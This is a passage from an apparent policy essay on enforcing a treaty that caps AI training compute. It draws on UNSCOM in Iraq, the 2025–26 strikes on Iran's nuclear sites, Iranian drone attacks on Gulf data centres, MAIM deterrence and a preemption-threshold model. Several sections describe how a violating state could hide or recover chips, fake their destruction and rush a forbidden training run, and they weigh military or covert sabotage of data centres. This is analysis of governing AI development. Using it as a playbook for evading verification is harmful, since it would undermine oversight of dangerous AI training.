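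A chip treaty could face the same difficulty. If the example state secretly shredded its H100s and threw away the records, nobody could tell whether it had destroyed the chips or moved them to another building. The MIRI draft would discourage this by counting scrapped chips as working until their destruction is certified. The treaty should also guarantee that sanctions end when the state complies, because a government that expects punishment either way has little reason to comply.

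Even with these improvements, a treaty body would lack the leverage UNSCOM had. Iraq had just lost a war, its main export was under embargo, and American aircraft patrolled parts of its airspace. A violator that had not been defeated would be much less likely to admit inspectors with such wide powers.

### Iran's bombed plants and missing uranium

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined nine days later. According to Reuters, the 12-day campaign destroyed or badly damaged all of Iran's enrichment plants except possibly a new one at Isfahan. The IAEA had planned to inspect that plant for the first time on the day the bombing began. Diplomats believe the plant is in a tunnel network that was among the targets.

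The strikes did more damage to the machines than any negotiated removal, but they ended the inspections that tracked the uranium. Iran would have enough for about ten bombs if it further enriched the unaccounted-for 440.9 kg of 60% uranium, by the IAEA's rule of thumb of roughly 42 kg per bomb.

A second war began on 28 February 2026, and attackers hit nuclear facilities again, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي* (2026) reported that IAEA head Rafael Grossi said in November that Tehran now tied the inspectors' return to a wider agreement. Iran shipped most of its enriched uranium abroad under the 2015 deal, but doing so again would first require locating the uranium.

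Bombing the example site would create a similar problem. If 1,000 of the 10,000 chips survived in the rubble, the state could dig them out, report that all 10,000 had burned, and use the survivors to reach the training ceiling in 12 days at another site. Inspectors at a shredder would have recorded every chip, but after an air strike the violator controls the wreckage.

An attack can also make a government try harder. The historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found that Iraq replaced a hesitant effort with a secret and much more determined nuclear weapons programme after Israel destroyed the Osirak reactor in 1981. A state whose data centre had been bombed might likewise spread its remaining chips among small sites that satellites can't identify.

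### Attacks on data centres in 2026

On 1 March 2026, the day after the Iran war began, Iranian drones struck Amazon data centres in the Gulf. According to CNN's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026), Iran was trying to counter stronger armed forces by causing economic damage, and it also attacked refineries and tourist attractions. The strikes were not an attempt to enforce limits on AI.

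More than six months later, sites in Abu Dhabi and Bahrain were still mostly offline, and Amazon had given no date for finishing repairs, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026). Iran had attacked in Bahrain more than once. In July it claimed to have destroyed Amazon's main data hub there with cruise missiles, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026).

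Force can therefore stop a data centre for far longer than seals can. But the attacks also hurt customers who had nothing to do with the war. Markovic (2026) reported in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* that some lost their data permanently. A strike on the example site would also hurt its lawful customers and might destroy the logs that inspectors needed.

Governments are already considering better protection for data centres. The United Arab Emirates is looking at putting them underground, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. If others follow, the threat of force will become less credible.

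Experts disagree about whether that would be bad. Delaney suggests that supporters of MAIM should want data centres in remote places, away from critical infrastructure, so that sabotage kills fewer people and is less likely to start a war. A treaty could require such sites when it consolidates declared chips. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, instead propose making the AI industry more resilient, partly to deter conflict over AI. Resilience might make a race between rivals more stable, but it would also protect a treaty violator.

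### A pretext for war

Critics can point to the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which toppled a government over weapons that it no longer had. Article XII forbids regime change, but the state that wants to attack also judges the evidence. Scher and colleagues reply that no agreement can prevent a state from doing what it thinks its security requires, so it is better to write down limits. That is partly reasonable, because a public statement of targets and conditions would at least let other governments notice when an operation went beyond them.

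The limits would do less to prevent honest mistakes. In August 1998, American missiles destroyed the Al-Shifa medicine factory in Sudan, largely because a soil sample supposedly contained an ingredient of nerve gas. The evidence later looked doubtful, and the United States never compensated the owner. Similarly, a 10 MW building with large chillers could be a secret training site or an ordinary data centre. The treaty could require the acting state to give its evidence to a technical panel within days and to pay for the damage if it was wrong. These requirements would make other governments check more carefully, though they would not stop a determined aggressor.

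### Violators with nuclear weapons

The United States and China are among the nine states with nuclear weapons, and their companies own most of the world's AI chips. The states best able to do forbidden training are therefore also the most dangerous to attack. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) points out that nobody knows how a rival would react to a strike on its AI infrastructure, and that the reaction would probably depend on how much its armed forces relied on AI.

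Limited attacks on nuclear powers don't always escalate. Ukraine has repeatedly hit air bases and refineries deep inside Russia, and India and Pakistan exchanged missile strikes for four days in May 2025 before agreeing to stop. But neither case involved an attempt to take away something that a nuclear power thought would decide its future.

Scher and colleagues expect leaders who understand the danger of superintelligence to be willing to use limited force against "rogue" development. They also propose that the United States and China lead the coalition, so that both want the treaty to survive. This plan deals better with smaller violators than with the two leaders, because if one leader cheated, the other would still have to decide whether to bomb a nuclear power.

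Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the danger comes from the race to superintelligence, whether or not anyone adopts MAIM. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) partly agrees, finding that both deterrence and an unrestrained race raise the risk of escalation. It adds that deterrence works peacefully only if governments believe they face a substantial risk of sabotage or military escalation when they push ahead. It also says that better hardware and algorithms will probably make any such arrangement temporary.

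Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. This approach suits the United States and China better than Article XII does, but they would have to establish that restraint before a crisis. If a nuclear-armed state already refuses to comply, the other parties would mostly have to rely on embargoes, expiring licences and perhaps covert sabotage.

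### Using the chips before losing them

A state that expects to lose its chips has a reason to use them immediately. If the other parties gave the example state 48 hours to surrender the chips, the site could finish a forbidden run before the deadline.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains why this pressure may be stronger with AI than with nuclear weapons. Suppose that a nuclear first strike would gain a state *V* if it succeeded, that it succeeds with probability *π*, that retaliation after a failed strike would cost *D*, and that the strike itself costs *I*. If waiting keeps the peace, striking pays only when

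*V* > (*I* + (1 − *π*) × *D*) ÷ *π*.

With *π* = 0.2, *D* = 100 and *I* = 10, the gain would have to exceed 450. If retaliation were twice as destructive, the threshold would be 850, so the prospect of a more destructive war makes both sides more cautious. In a race to build general AI, waiting offers less protection, because a rival may cause the catastrophe anyway.

A treaty could restore a state's reason to wait by assuring it that its rivals have stopped training too. But the violator will find this hard to believe if it suspects that the other parties have hidden chips of their own. Letting it inspect their sites might do more to end a standoff than threatening it again.

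The parties could also act without warning. Article XII normally requires milder measures before force, but it makes an exception for emergencies and "time-sensitive situations". The example site needs only 1.2 days to reach the ceiling, so an impatient government could claim the exception in almost every case. Hendrycks and Khoja's gradual escalation gives a rival time to back down from a project that takes months, but it is too slow for a run of this size, which would be over before the second step.

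However, one training run at the ceiling would probably not be a disaster. Companies have already released many models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and Scher and colleagues deliberately set the limit low to leave a margin for error. With today's algorithms, the other parties could usually take several days to cut off supplies, offer terms and seek the Security Council's approval before anyone attacked. They would have less time if the state had found a much more efficient way to train, or if it already had a dangerous model and needed the chips only to run it.
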